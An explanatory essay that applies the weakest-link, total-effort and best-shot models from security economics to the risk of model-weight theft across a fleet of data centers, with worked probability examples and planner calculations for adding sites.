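# Weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models of security, applied to fleets that hold model weights

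## The three rules and what they are asked about a fleet

Weakest link, total effort and best shot are three models from the economics of security, each a rule for combining many separate defences into one level of protection. Under the weakest link, protection equals that of the least-defended part. Under total effort it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and under best shot it equals that of the strongest defence. Economists illustrated the rules with dykes and city walls, and writers on computer security later applied them to software. The rules can also be applied to a newer case, the group of data centers behind a commercial AI model.

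Suppose an operator serves a model from ten data centers, each with its own copy, and considers opening an eleventh. The rules disagree about whether this makes theft of the model more likely, as well as by how much. Under the total-effort rule, protection adds up across sites, so a well-guarded eleventh site could reduce the risk. Under the weakest-link rule, protection is only as good as that of the worst-guarded site, so an eleventh site can leave the risk unchanged or raise it, but cannot lower it.

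### What a thief takes

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. For the largest models they fill terabytes of storage, and whoever copies them can run the model. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, names only two other things that a thief would need. One is computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, the structure that the developers chose before training, which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the weights. The thief avoids the much larger cost of training the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though both the models and the prices are old.

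The loss is also permanent, because a thief can copy the file at will and the owner cannot recall the copies. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Because one copy is enough, the models below treat the first theft as a total loss. This simplifies slightly, because if a government steals the weights and keeps quiet about it, the other copies are still worth guarding against everyone else. But the other nine buildings no longer protect the weights from that government, however secure they are.

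A site is one data center that serves the model and holds a usable copy of the weights. A region is a group of sites that share a location, local staff, a network and local management systems. The fleet is all the sites that serve one model, whoever owns them.

Customers reach these models over the internet and expect an answer at any hour. An operator that kept a single copy in a vault with no network connection could not serve them. RAND notes that this need for high availability limits how far an operator can isolate a model. Operators therefore keep many copies in working, connected buildings.

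### Minimum, sum and maximum

Effort means whatever an operator spends on protecting a site, in money, work or inconvenience. Write x₁ for the effort at the first site, x₂ for the second, and so on up to xₙ. A composition function, F, is the rule that turns these separate efforts into one level of protection:

- weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

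If three sites make efforts of 2, 3 and 5, protection is 2 under the weakest link, 10 under total effort and 5 under best shot. One more unit of effort raises protection under the weakest link only if it goes to the first site, and under best shot only if it goes to the third. Under total effort, it helps equally at any site.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city's walls. In the total-effort case, a single wall protects the city, and its strength is the sum of the builders' efforts. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height, and its lowest point determines how well the city is protected. In the best-shot case, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

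Anderson and Moore's review *The Economics of Information Security* (*Science*, October 2006) also uses a medieval city, but it varies the kind of war rather than the wall. If the threat is a siege and each family maintains one stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle disputes by single combat, it depends on the most valiant knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the combined efforts of all the citizens. The citizens are the same in all three cases, so whether a system is "a weakest-link system" can depend on the attack.

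The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the rules in 1983. He wanted to know how much people would voluntarily contribute to public goods, such as flood protection, that everyone in a community enjoys at once. The same question applies to fleets once sites have different owners. His best-known example is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*: each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own shore, and the sea floods the whole island once it tops the lowest dyke. Vicary added a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and a textbook that Hirshleifer co-wrote uses a chain bridge with one link for each member of the community. For best shot, Anderson and Moore report in *Information Security Economics*, another version of their survey, that Hirshleifer described a city under missile attack, whose safety depends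 on the single best defensive shot.

Brooks objects that nothing in the Anarchia story stops an islander from building a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side. If two people each hold half of a square island, this means walling three side-lengths instead of two, which costs half as much again, but the neighbour's laziness then no longer matters. The island is therefore a weakest-link case only as long as nobody builds inner walls. Model weights seem to fit the weakest-link rule better than the island does, because the sites all hold the same secret, and a site that walls itself off completely can still lose it through a neighbour.

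Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, later corrected one diagram in the original paper. The diagram showed the weakest-link case with two contributors, A and B, and its lines joined outcomes that A would find equally good. Those lines had a bend where they should have been straight. As long as A's dyke is the lower one, A's safety depends only on the height of that dyke, so extra height on B's dyke cannot make up for a cut in A's. The correction did not change the argument about where the two contributors end up.

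He added that the bent lines would have been closer to right for a family of rules that lie between the sum and the minimum. Under these rules, the efforts are ranked from smallest to largest, each is multiplied by a set number, and the results are added. If every multiplier is 1, the result is total effort. If the smallest effort has a multiplier of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest link. With multipliers of 1, ½ and ¼, the three sites above come to 2 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 4.75, and a unit of effort at the strongest site counts a quarter as much as a unit at the weakest. These blends matter because pure cases may be uncommon. Varian ends his city example by remarking that many systems mix the three.

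Software is one such mixture. Anderson and Moore write that a program's correctness can depend on the minimum effort, because the most careless programmer can introduce the flaw that lets an attacker in. Testing is closer to total effort, since every extra tester may find something. In their *Science* review, the best shot comes from "an individual champion", and the other version gives the security architect as an example. They conclude that software companies should employ more testers, and fewer but more competent programmers.

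A fleet operator plausibly has work of all these kinds. Crews at each site patch machines and check badges, testers look for holes in the serving software that every site runs, and somebody designs the scheme that controls access to the weights. When an eleventh site opens, the operator needs another crew but not another person to design the access scheme. The rule that governs the risk from the new site therefore depends largely on which job's failures an attacker would exploit.

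### One fleet, two kinds of failure

The rule also depends on what counts as failure. An operator of ten sites has at least two failures to worry about, an outage and theft of the weights. Copies protect against an outage because one surviving site keeps the model running, but each copy also gives a thief another place to steal the weights from, and breaching one site is enough.

Suppose a fleet has two sites, each holding a copy of the weights. Each site has a 2% chance of an outage on any given day and a 2% chance of a breach in any given year. Assume for now that outages and breaches at one site are independent of those at the other. Both sites are then down on 0.04% of days, so the second copy cuts the risk of a total outage fiftyfold. But at least one site is breached in 3.96% of years, so the second copy also nearly doubles the risk of theft.

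So for the same sites, availability roughly follows the best-shot rule and secrecy roughly follows the weakest-link rule. Best shot somewhat overstates availability, because one surviving site could hardly carry the traffic of ten. How many customers still get an answer depends on how many sites are up, which is closer to a sum. Availability also doesn't follow best shot in every system. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* describes power grids and oil pipelines as systems in which the failure of any one component may disable the whole network. Their components depend on each other, unlike the sites of a fleet, which can stand in for each other.

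The names can also cause confusion because they swap when viewed from the attacker's side. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on games in which two sides divide their forces over many contests, describes the defender as having a weakest-link aim, because it must hold every vulnerability, and the attacker as having a best-shot aim, because it needs only one breach. Both names describe the same contest, since the two sides' chances of success add up to one. From here on, the names refer to the defenders' efforts.

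### Notation and the running fleet

To compare the rules, the same invented fleet runs through everything that follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the running fleet |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of sites | 10, with an eleventh under consideration |
| xᵢ | effort at site i | about 3.91 at each existing site |
| pᵢ | yearly chance that an attacker breaches site i | 2% at each existing site; 2% or 5% at the eleventh |
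| c | cost of one unit of effort | the same at every site |
| V | the stake: the loss that theft of the weights would cause | left open |

All these figures are made up. The 2% yearly breach chance keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, and a real site's could be far lower or higher.

The model here relates a site's effort xᵢ to its breach chance pᵢ by pᵢ = exp(−xᵢ). Each further unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so each unit reduces the risk by less than the one before. A breach chance of 2% corresponds to an effort of 3.91 and one of 5% to an effort of 3.00, so bringing a 5% site up to the 2% standard of the others costs about 0.92c.

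The form has precedents. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), a paper on how to get separate users to invest in security, writes weakest-link risk as exp(−min x) and charges every user the same cost c per unit of effort. *BASCPS* (2020), which follows attackers from one part of an industrial system to the next, starts from a default chance of compromise and lets it fall with investment, faster or slower according to how sensitive that part is to spending. It places its formula in a class "commonly considered in security economics". The default chance is a real improvement on the simpler form, under which a site with no effort at all is certain to suffer a breach within the year. For comparing rules the simpler form will do. (Readers who go back to Varian should note that his P is the chance that the system works. Here p is the chance of a breach.)

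The owner of a single, isolated site should minimize the expected loss plus the cost of protection, V·exp(−x) + c·x. More effort lowers this total until the chance of a breach, exp(−x), falls to c/V. An owner who stops at 2% is therefore acting as if theft would cost fifty times as much as one unit of effort, and an owner who stops at 5% as if it would cost twenty times as much. The calculation changes for a fleet because a theft from one site exposes the secret that all the sites hold.

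Marginal risk is how much the yearly chance of somebody stealing the weights changes when the operator adds one site or region. If R(n) is that chance for a fleet of n sites, the marginal risk of the eleventh site is R(11) − R(10), in percentage points a year. The marginal risk of a region is the chance with all its sites added minus the chance without them.

In any fleet where a single breach is enough, an eleventh site that leaves the other ten unchanged makes a difference only in years when an attacker breaches it and none of the others. Its marginal risk is therefore between zero and its own chance of being breached, which means 0 to 2 points for the better candidate and 0 to 5 for the worse. The marginal risk is at the top of that range if the eleventh site is never breached in the same year as another site, and at the bottom if it is breached only in years when another site is too.

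The proviso is strong, because a new site may draw experienced guards away from the existing sites, open a path into their networks, or lead attackers to change their target. Any of these would also change the breach chances of the other ten, and the marginal risk could then fall above or below the range.

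## Weakest link: one breached site loses the weights

"Weakest link" can refer to two different models. Under the minimum rule, a fleet is as safe as its worst site. Under the series rule, the fleet loses the weights if an attacker breaches any one site, so every site adds risk, not only the worst one. If ten sites each have an independent 2% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance of theft that year is 2% under the minimum rule and 18.3% under the series rule.

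### The minimum rule and the series rule

Hirshleifer defined the minimum rule for situations in which each member of a community has a veto over how much the community gets. Under this rule, the risk to the example fleet is the largest of the pᵢ. Adding an eleventh site at 2% leaves the fleet's risk at 2%, but adding one at 5% raises it to 5%, however far below 5% the other ten are.

The series rule comes from engineering. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, an online textbook chapter for civil engineers, defines a series system as one in which the failure of any single component brings down the whole. Its examples, a chain and a ring of dikes, are nearly the economists' own. The arithmetic is different, because the engineers start from the chance that every component survives. If breaches at different sites are independent, that chance is the product of the sites' separate chances of holding,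 and the chance of theft is whatever remains:

R(n) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For ten sites at 2%, the product is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.817, which leaves 18.3%.

Engineers seem to have confused the two rules during the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) reports that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, exploding on the launching pad or falling into the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who joined as a consultant, worked out that the reliability of such a machine is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. A machine with a hundred parts, each 99% reliable, works only about 37% of the time. According to a textbook chapter on the website Technocrazed, the engineers had first expected the whole to be as reliable as its least reliable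 part, then tried the average of all the parts, which was even further off. Lecture slides at Monash University also describe Lusser's law as replacing a "weak link" model, but for the V-2. The accounts differ in their details, but treating a ten-site fleet as a 2% risk would be the same mistake.

The two rules, minimum and product, give the same number when every component's reliability is either 0 or 1. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, describes an earlier model of his with this property, from *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory* (2002). In it, each player either pays a fixed cost to make one component perfectly reliable, or pays nothing and leaves it with no reliability. This agreement between the rules may be partly why one name covers both models. The rules give different results once each component has a small chance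 of failing, as any real data center does.

The minimum rule gives the right probability if breaches always coincide, so that no better site is breached in a year when the worst one isn't. Faults that sites share can move a fleet partway toward that condition. The rule is also right if there is only one attacker, who makes a single attempt and targets the worst site. Attackers with several attempts bring the fleet closer to the series rule.

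Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, measure a system's protection by the cost of the cheapest attack on it, which their defender tries to make as high as possible. If a break-in that is sure to succeed costs an attacker $5 million at any of ten sites, adding an eleventh site at the same standard leaves the cost of stealing the weights at $5 million. Azaiez and Bier call this goal only a proxy for deterring attacks, since a defender who pursued it could raise the cost far beyond what any attacker could pay. They find it reasonable where the defender knows little about the attackers' resources, but less plausible where an attack costs almost nothing to launch. Their example is computer attacks, which are a large part of what a fleet operator worries about. Knowing the cost of an attack also doesn't give the yearly chance of theft, which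 is the quantity at issue here.

### What an eleventh site adds

Under the series rule with independent breaches, the marginal risk of a new site is

R(n+1) − R(n) = p_new × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

or the new site's own breach chance multiplied by the chance that all the others hold. For a whole region, p_new becomes the chance that at least one of the region's sites fails.

| Running fleet | Minimum rule | Series rule |
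|---|---|---|
| ten sites at 2% | 2% | 18.3% |
| plus an eleventh at 2% | 2% | 19.9% |
| plus an eleventh at 5% | 5% | 22.4% |
| plus a region of three sites at 2% | 2% | 23.1% |

The eleventh site at 2% therefore adds 1.6 percentage points under the series rule, and the one at 5% adds 4.1. Under the minimum rule, the first adds nothing and the second adds 3 points. Neither rule always gives the larger increase for a new site, although the series rule gives the higher total in every row. Under the series rule, any new site that could be breached adds some risk, and even one with a 0.1% chance of breach would add 0.08 points.

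Each new site adds slightly less risk than the one before. If every site has a 2% yearly chance of being breached, the second site adds 1.96 percentage points to the fleet's yearly risk of theft, the eleventh adds 1.63 and the fifty-first adds 0.73. Later sites are as likely to be breached as earlier ones, but a breach at a new site changes the outcome only if no other site is breached that year, which is less likely in a larger fleet. With fifty sites, the yearly chance of theft is already 64%.

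The same effect means a new site adds slightly more risk to a well-guarded fleet. If the ten existing sites each had a breach chance of 0.1%, an eleventh at 2% would add 1.98 percentage points instead of 1.63. An operator who looked only at marginal risk would find the new site easiest to accept where security was already poor, but the smaller increase is a weak reason to relax security.

For quick estimates, the fleet's risk is roughly np, the number of sites times the breach chance of each. This gives 20% for the running fleet instead of 18.3%, because the sum counts a year with two breaches twice. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a page from an engineering software company's manual, accepts the same shortcut for small failure probabilities and warns that the total can exceed 1. Sixty sites at 2% would come to 120%, when the true figure is about 70%. The companion page, PTC's *Explicit Modeling*,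 calls the error generally negligible when failure rates and exposure times are small. For a fleet, np must be small, not just p, since the estimate is too high by a fraction of roughly np/2, or about a tenth when np is 20%. If each of the ten sites had a breach chance of 0.2%, the estimate would be 2.00% against a true 1.98%.

### Where the next unit of effort helps

Under the series rule, extra effort still reduces risk most at the weakest site, though its advantage over other sites is smaller than under the minimum rule. Take the fleet with an eleventh site at 5%, and suppose the operator has another 0.92 units of effort available, enough to bring that site to 2%. Adding it there lowers the fleet's risk from 22.4% to 19.9%. Adding it to one of the ten better sites would take that site from 2% to 0.8% and the fleet to 21.4%. The second choice therefore reduces the fleet's risk by about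 40% as much as the first, whereas under the minimum rule it would not reduce it at all.

Economists have rules of this softer kind too. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a family in which extra effort counts for more when it comes from a low contributor than from a high one. The simplest version is

G = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ negative

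where G is the resulting level of protection and ρ sets how nearly the smallest effort decides it. For efforts of 2, 3 and 5, G is 0.97 when ρ is −1 and just under 2 when ρ is −10. As ρ falls further, the formula approaches the minimum, 2.

At ρ = −1, the combined protection is lower than the lowest of the three efforts. The series rule also makes a fleet weaker than its weakest site, and each added site widens the gap. Under this rule, ten sites with an effort of 3.91 each protect the weights only as well as a single site with an effort of 1.70.

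### The same budget over more sites

Suppose instead that the operator adds the eleventh site without increasing the security budget. The original ten sites used 39.1 units of effort in total, so each of the eleven gets 3.56 units and its breach chance rises to about 2.9%. The fleet's risk becomes about 2.9% under the minimum rule and about 27% under the series rule.

An even split is the best use of that budget under either rule, so dividing it differently wouldn't avoid the increase. The ten old sites account for almost 7 of the 9 points added under the series rule, because each is now a little easier to breach, and the new site accounts for only about 2. A risk assessment of the new site alone would miss most of the increase.

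Spreading a fixed budget over more sites raises the risk quickly. If the operator doubled the fleet to twenty sites on the same budget, each site would get half its former effort. With p = exp(−x), halving the effort changes each site's breach chance to its square root, so 2% becomes 14%. The fleet's risk would be 14% under the minimum rule and 95% under the series rule.

To hold the series-rule risk at 18.3% with eleven sites, the operator would have to cut each site's breach risk to 1.82%. That takes a total of 44.1 units, so a fleet with 10% more sites needs a security budget almost 13% larger. Most of the extra goes to the new site, but each old site also needs slightly more to offset the risk the new one adds.

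These figures assume that all security spending is local, but some is shared, since one access scheme can serve any number of sites. If half of each site's 3.91 units came from shared work, and only the local half had to be spread across more sites, the fleet's risk would rise to about 23% instead of 27%.

### What a planner would choose

An operator could also respond to the eleventh site by reconsidering how much to spend at every site. In the model below, a single planner sets the effort at each site and loses V if anyone steals the weights from any of them. The derivation is not a published result. It applies Varian's method with the stake held fixed as the fleet grows.

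Under the minimum rule, effort above the lowest level buys nothing, so every site should get the same effort x. The planner minimizes

V·exp(−x) + n·c·x

This is the isolated owner's calculation with nc in place of c, so the planner stops when exp(−x) = nc/V. Under this rule, exp(−x) is also the fleet's risk, so the planner accepts a risk of nc/V, which rises by c/V with each additional site.

Under the series rule, the planner minimizes V·R(n) + c(x₁ + … + xₙ). Effort at one site now helps only in years when the other sites hold, so the balance for site i is

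pᵢ × (the chance that the other n − 1 sites hold) = c/V

If the fleet's risk is small, that chance is close to 1 and each site's risk settles at about c/V. With n sites, the fleet's risk is about nc/V, as before.

Suppose that V is a thousand times c and the fleet has ten sites. Under the minimum rule, the planner holds each site's chance of a breach at 1%, and the fleet's risk is also 1%. Under the series rule, each site's chance is about 0.1%, and the fleet's risk is again about 1%. An eleventh site raises the fleet's risk to 1.1% in both cases. The fleet risks match closely because, under both rules, a small increase in effort at every site costs nc per unit and reduces the fleet's risk at a rate roughly equal to that risk. The planner stops when V times the risk equals nc. The match depends on the exponential formula, and the two rules could give different fleet risks if effort affected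 the chance of a breach in another way.

However, the planner needs about 4.6 units of effort per site under the minimum rule and about 6.9 under the series rule.

So a new site makes theft more likely even when the planner re-optimises everything. The planner could cancel the increase, but doing so would cost more than it saved. The site may still be worth opening. With V at a thousand times c, the eleventh site costs a series-rule planner about 6.9c in protection and roughly c in expected loss, so it is worth opening if it brings in more than that total each year. If a unit of effort costs more at the new site, perhaps because trustworthy staff are hard to find there, the added risk rises in proportion, to about 2c/V at a unit cost of 2c.

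The approximation is rougher for the running fleet. A series-rule planner who chose a 2% breach risk at each of ten sites would have a stake of only about 60c, which makes c/V about 1.7 points. Solving the balance exactly for eleven sites gives a fleet risk of 20.4%, an increase of 2.1 points. The eleventh site would add only 1.6 points if the other ten stayed at 2%, but the planner now lets the risk at every site rise to about 2.05%, because protecting one site is worth less when the weights are more likely to leak from another. With a stake this small, by thirteen sites the planner would do better to spend nothing on security. The formula nc/V is safe to use only when the stake is much larger than nc.

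Hausken's 2007 paper also has one defender with a fixed stake in a series system, but adds an attacker who invests against each component. As the number of components grows, both sides invest less in each one, and the defender ends up worse off and the attacker better off. If all components are alike and each side's chance of winning one equals its share of the effective effort there, Hausken's formula implies that a defender of ten components gains anything only if its ratio of unit cost to stake is less than a ninth of the attacker's. For eleven components, the limit is a tenth.

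### Why Varian's identical agents stay equally safe

Varian's 2004 chapter contains a result that appears to contradict all this. His Fact 7 concerns a weakest-link system with n identical agents, each of whom gains 1 if the system works and pays 1 per unit of effort. Let P(x) be the chance that the system works, and P′(x) the amount that one more unit of effort adds to it. The planner's condition is

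n·P′(x) = n

The two n's cancel, so the best level of effort and the resulting reliability are the same for two agents as for two hundred. Agents who each choose their own effort reach the same level, at least in the best Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only their own).

The n on the right reflects the cost of raising effort everywhere, which a fleet also bears. Each new agent adds another unit of benefit from a working system, which is why n also appears on the left. With a single stake, the condition becomes V·P′(x) = nc, so n no longer cancels and the best level of effort falls as n rises.

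Whether the fleet resembles Varian's system therefore depends on whether a theft does more damage when there are more sites. Much of the loss probably doesn't depend on the number of sites. A thief gets the same file from a fleet of eleven sites as from a fleet of ten, avoids the same training cost, and can do the same harm with the model. Some of the loss might grow, because operators usually open sites to serve more customers, and a competitor running the stolen weights could take some of that business. If the stake rose in proportion to the number of sites, the planner's risk would stay constant, as in Fact 7. If 10% more sites came with a 5% larger stake, the risk would rise by about 5% of its old value instead of 10%. But a larger stake should count here only if opening the site causes it. A site added as a backup, or to answer customers in one city faster, hardly changes what the weights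 are worth to a thief.

Varian's Fact 4 states that, for two agents, the planner's best reliability is always lower under the weakest link than under total effort. A weakest-link system needs effort from both agents, while under total effort the agent with the lower cost can supply it all. With the exponential formula and identical agents, the chance of failure is exactly twice as high under the weakest link. The n in nc/V appears for the same reason, since all n agents must supply each unit of protection.

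In Fact 5, Varian lets costs differ between agents and writes that weakest-link systems become increasingly unreliable as the number of agents increases. His equations support this for agents who decide separately, because the agent with the highest cost of effort sets the level for all. For a planner the condition is P′(x) = c̄, where c̄ is the average cost, which does not tend to rise as more agents join. So the decline in reliability in Fact 5 applies to fleets with many owners. The planner's nc/V has a different cause, the fixed stake, and appears even when every site is identical.

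### When sites differ in quality

Varian points out that when agents are drawn at random, the order statistics (the sample's values in ranked order) are what matter. He is concerned with the highest and lowest costs of effort. The same mathematics applies to each site's chance of being breached if sites turn out more or less secure than the operator intended. Security under the minimum rule then depends on the site with the highest chance of a breach.

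Suppose each new site independently has a 90% chance of being a good site, with a 2% chance of being breached, and a 10% chance of being a bad one, with a 5% chance. A fleet of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one bad site, and a fleet of eleven has a 69% chance. The expected breach chance of the worst site rises from 3.95% to 4.06%. Adding a site can only raise this figure, because the new site either leaves the worst site as it was or becomes the new worst.

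If breach chances vary continuously and all sites come from the same pool, an eleventh site has a one-in-eleven chance of being the worst yet. Under the minimum rule, most new sites therefore leave the fleet's security unchanged, but an occasional one lowers it a good deal. The size of the drop depends on how bad a site can get. If breach chances are spread evenly between 1% and 3%, the eleventh site raises the expected worst chance from 2.82% to 2.83%, and it can never pass 3%. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same 2% average, so that most sites are good and a few are much worse, the expected worst chance rises from 5.9% to 6.0% and keeps rising as the fleet grows.

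Under the series rule, variation in site quality doesn't change the expected risk, as long as the sites' qualities are independent draws. Any pool with an average breach chance of 2% has an expected risk of 18.3% for ten sites and 19.9% for eleven. An operator who accepts the minimum rule should look for the rare terrible site, while one who accepts the series rule gains as much from lowering the breach chance by 0.3 percentage points at each of ten sites as from lowering it by about 3 points at one.

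Real sites are not drawn at random. An operator may use the best locations first, which would give the eleventh site more than a one-in-eleven chance of being the worst, or it may build newer sites to a higher standard, which would lower that chance. It can also inspect a site before sending the weights there and reject the bad ones. It would have to rely on inspection because breaches are too rare for a site's record to help much. A site with a 5% annual chance of a breach goes twenty years on average between years with a breach, and a site with a 2% chance goes fifty.

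## Total effort: protection as a sum or an average

Total-effort models measure protection as either a sum or an average. Varian adds up everyone's efforts, while *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) divides that sum by the number of participants, which keeps protection on a scale from 0 to 1. For a fixed group, the division changes only the units. The choice matters when a fleet grows, because any effort at a new site raises the sum but raises the average only if it exceeds the average effort at the existing sites.

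### The sum

With p = exp(−x), a fleet that the sum of its efforts protects has a yearly chance of theft of

exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For ten sites that each have a 2% chance of being breached in a year, this probability is about one in 10¹⁷. An eleventh site with a 5% chance makes it twenty times smaller, and even a site with a 90% chance would cut it by a tenth. Adding a site can never reduce protection under this rule, because effort cannot be negative.

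If breaches are independent, the product on the right is also the chance that attackers breach every site in the same year. The sum therefore describes a thief who has to breach every site. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the sum is an implausible model of theft from a fleet.

### The average

In Grossklags and colleagues' model, an attack arrives with some fixed probability, and the average protection is the chance that it fails. Write eᵢ for the chance that site i withstands an attack, and ē for the average over the fleet. A new site changes the average by

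(e_new − ē) / (n + 1)

Adding an eleventh site with a 5% risk to the example fleet changes the average protection by (0.95 − 0.98)/11, or −0.0027, so the fleet's risk rises from 2% to 2.27%. An eleventh site at 2% leaves the fleet's risk unchanged, and one at 1% lowers it to 1.91%.

An attacker who makes one attempt a year, at a site picked at random, poses exactly this risk. Ten times out of eleven the attempt lands on an old site and succeeds 2% of the time, and once in eleven it lands on the new site and succeeds 5% of the time:

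10/11 × 2% + 1/11 × 5% = 2.27%

(Averaging the efforts x, instead of the chances, gives 2.17%, which does not match the random strike.)

| Running fleet | Sum | Average | Series rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten sites at 2% | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2% | 18.3% |
| plus an eleventh at 2% | 50 times lower | 2% | 19.9% |
| plus an eleventh at 5% | 20 times lower | 2.27% | 22.4% |
| plus a region of three sites at 2% | 125,000 times lower | 2% | 23.1% |

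A well-guarded new site lowers the average risk because it draws some attempts away from the others. That benefit shrinks if attackers try again elsewhere. An attacker who strikes three different sites at random succeeds 5.9% of the time against the ten-site fleet and 6.7% once the 5% site joins. The new site therefore adds about three times as much risk as it does when the attacker strikes only once. If the attacker tries every site, the series rule applies again.

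The choice between the average and the series rule therefore depends partly on whether a new site attracts new attempts or only shares the existing ones. A government that wants a particular model may plan the same number of operations however many data centers serve it. But criminals who scan the internet for any open server will find each new site too.

### What a planner would choose

Under the sum, a unit of effort helps equally at any site, so the planner buys all of it from the cheapest supplier, as Varian shows for two agents. Agents who decide separately free ride on each other, so they do too little in total. With a fixed stake V and total effort X, the planner stops when exp(−X) = c/V, as the owner of a single isolated site would, regardless of the number of sites. If V is a thousand times c, the planner accepts a risk of 0.1% and buys 6.9 units of effort for the whole fleet. With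 the same stake and ten sites, the planner would buy about 46 units under the minimum rule and 69 under the series rule.

A new site changes this result only if it can supply effort more cheaply. If the eleventh site could do the work at half the price, the planner would move all of it there and the risk would fall to 0.05%. According to Varian's Fact 5, total-effort systems become more reliable as agents join, because the lowest cost of effort in the group is likely to fall as the group grows. According to his Fact 6, the best total effort also rises with the number of identical agents, but this effect disappears when the stake is fixed.

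The planner concentrates the work in one place because every unit of work costs the same. The general model in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* lets each further unit cost more than the last, as happens when a team runs out of easy improvements. A planner would then spread the work, and an extra site could help a little by taking on some of it.

If protection is the average instead, one more unit of effort at one site raises it by only 1/n, so the planner minimizes V·exp(−X/n) + c·X and accepts a risk of nc/V. The random strike gives the same risk, because each site faces only one attempt in n and so justifies proportionally less protection. The minimum rule also gives nc/V. Adding an eleventh site at the old standard therefore leaves the average unchanged, but a planner who reconsiders the whole budget lets the risk rise from 1% to 1.1%.

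Grossklags and colleagues reach a more optimistic result for their planner, who protects everyone whenever a unit of protection costs less than one participant's expected loss, however large the group. As with Varian's identical agents, each of the N participants has a separate loss to avoid, which cancels the division by N. A fleet operator has only one loss to avoid, so it spends on protection only if the expected loss exceeds N times the cost of a unit, the same condition that Grossklags and colleagues derive for a selfish participant.

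### Efforts that count for more

Some people's work protects the fleet more than others'. In weighted total effort, each effort has a multiplier, and for a single stake the risk becomes

exp(−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ))

With a multiplier of 3, one unit of effort does as much good as three ordinary units. The planner again buys only from the supplier whose effort achieves the most per unit of cost. Suppose a central security team has a multiplier of 3, each site's crew has a multiplier of 1, and all charge the same. The planner then pays only the central team, buys about 2.7 units instead of 6.9, and cuts the risk from c/V to c/(3V).

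*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* analyzes a related case, a star-shaped network. The hub's effort protects every user, while an outer user's effort protects only that user and the hub. The planner has only the hub invest, since a unit of effort there protects everyone a unit elsewhere would protect, as well as the other outer users.

This conclusion is risky to apply to a centrally managed fleet, even though such a fleet looks like a star. The model adds the hub's effort to the outer user's own, so enough central work can replace local work completely. But better software from headquarters will not stop a technician from walking out of a data center with a storage drive. To cover that kind of theft, the model needs a separate term for the local crew's effort, so that central spending cannot make up for a lack of it.

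Multipliers can also describe an attacker who prefers some sites. If the attacker is twice as likely to pick the new 5% site as any one of the others, the fleet's risk is 2.5% instead of 2.27%. As the attacker's preference for the worst site grows, the weighted average approaches 5%, the figure under the minimum rule.

### Work on what every site shares

The sum fits a fleet best where people test, monitor and repair software that every site runs. Varian's motivating case is similar work by a team of programmers and system administrators, whose combined effort determines how reliable a system is.

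When sites search for flaws in software they share, their protection depends on the sum of their efforts. Suppose each site has a team of engineers who test the shared serving software, and each team has an independent 20% chance of finding a given flaw before an attacker does. With ten teams, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. An eleventh team reduces that to 8.6%. Multiplying the chances of a miss is the same as adding efforts under the exponential formula. Monitoring can work in the same way if an alarm at one site warns all the others.

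This benefit is real but probably smaller than the risk the site adds. Suppose a serious flaw appears in the shared software one year in ten and leads to theft unless one of the teams finds it. Under the series rule for local breaches, an eleventh site with a 2% chance of breach then adds 1.4 percentage points to the risk of theft if it brings its own testers, compared with 1.6 in a fleet without such flaws. The operator could also hire the testers without opening the site.

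Extra testers help only if they look where others haven't. Finding a flaw is a total-effort problem, but fixing it across the fleet is closer to a weakest-link problem. One engineer can write a patch for the whole fleet, but each site has to install it, and an attacker can still use the flaw at whichever site is slowest.

### A plan that is valuable only when whole

Grossklags and colleagues write that average effort matters when an attacker wants to take over most of the machines in a network one by one. Their example, which seems close to model weights, is a building plan for a new technology. The plan is spread across a company's network and is "considerably more valuable to an attacker, if obtained in its entirety".

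Suppose the plan is split into ten equal pieces, each at a different site with a 2% chance of being breached in a year. The average correctly gives the share of the plan a thief can expect to get in that year, 2%. But expected share is a poor measure of the loss if the value lies in having the whole plan. If breaches are independent, the chance of getting more than half the pieces is about one in 80 million, and the chance of getting all ten is one in 10¹⁷, which is the figure the sum gives. The example therefore supports Varian's sum better than it supports the average it is meant to illustrate.

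Model weights are also worth far more whole than in part. But every site in a fleet holds all ten pieces, so the same breach chances give an 18.3% chance of losing everything. An operator could split the weights so that no location held a usable copy, but those locations would not be sites in the sense used here.

### The thief's total effort

Total effort also appears on the attacker's side. Another of Grossklags and colleagues' examples is a file that many machines transfer in parallel, as in BitTorrent, where the speed depends on the machines' combined effort. Their attacker wants to slow the transfer, whereas in a theft of weights the thief makes the transfer and the operator wants to slow it.

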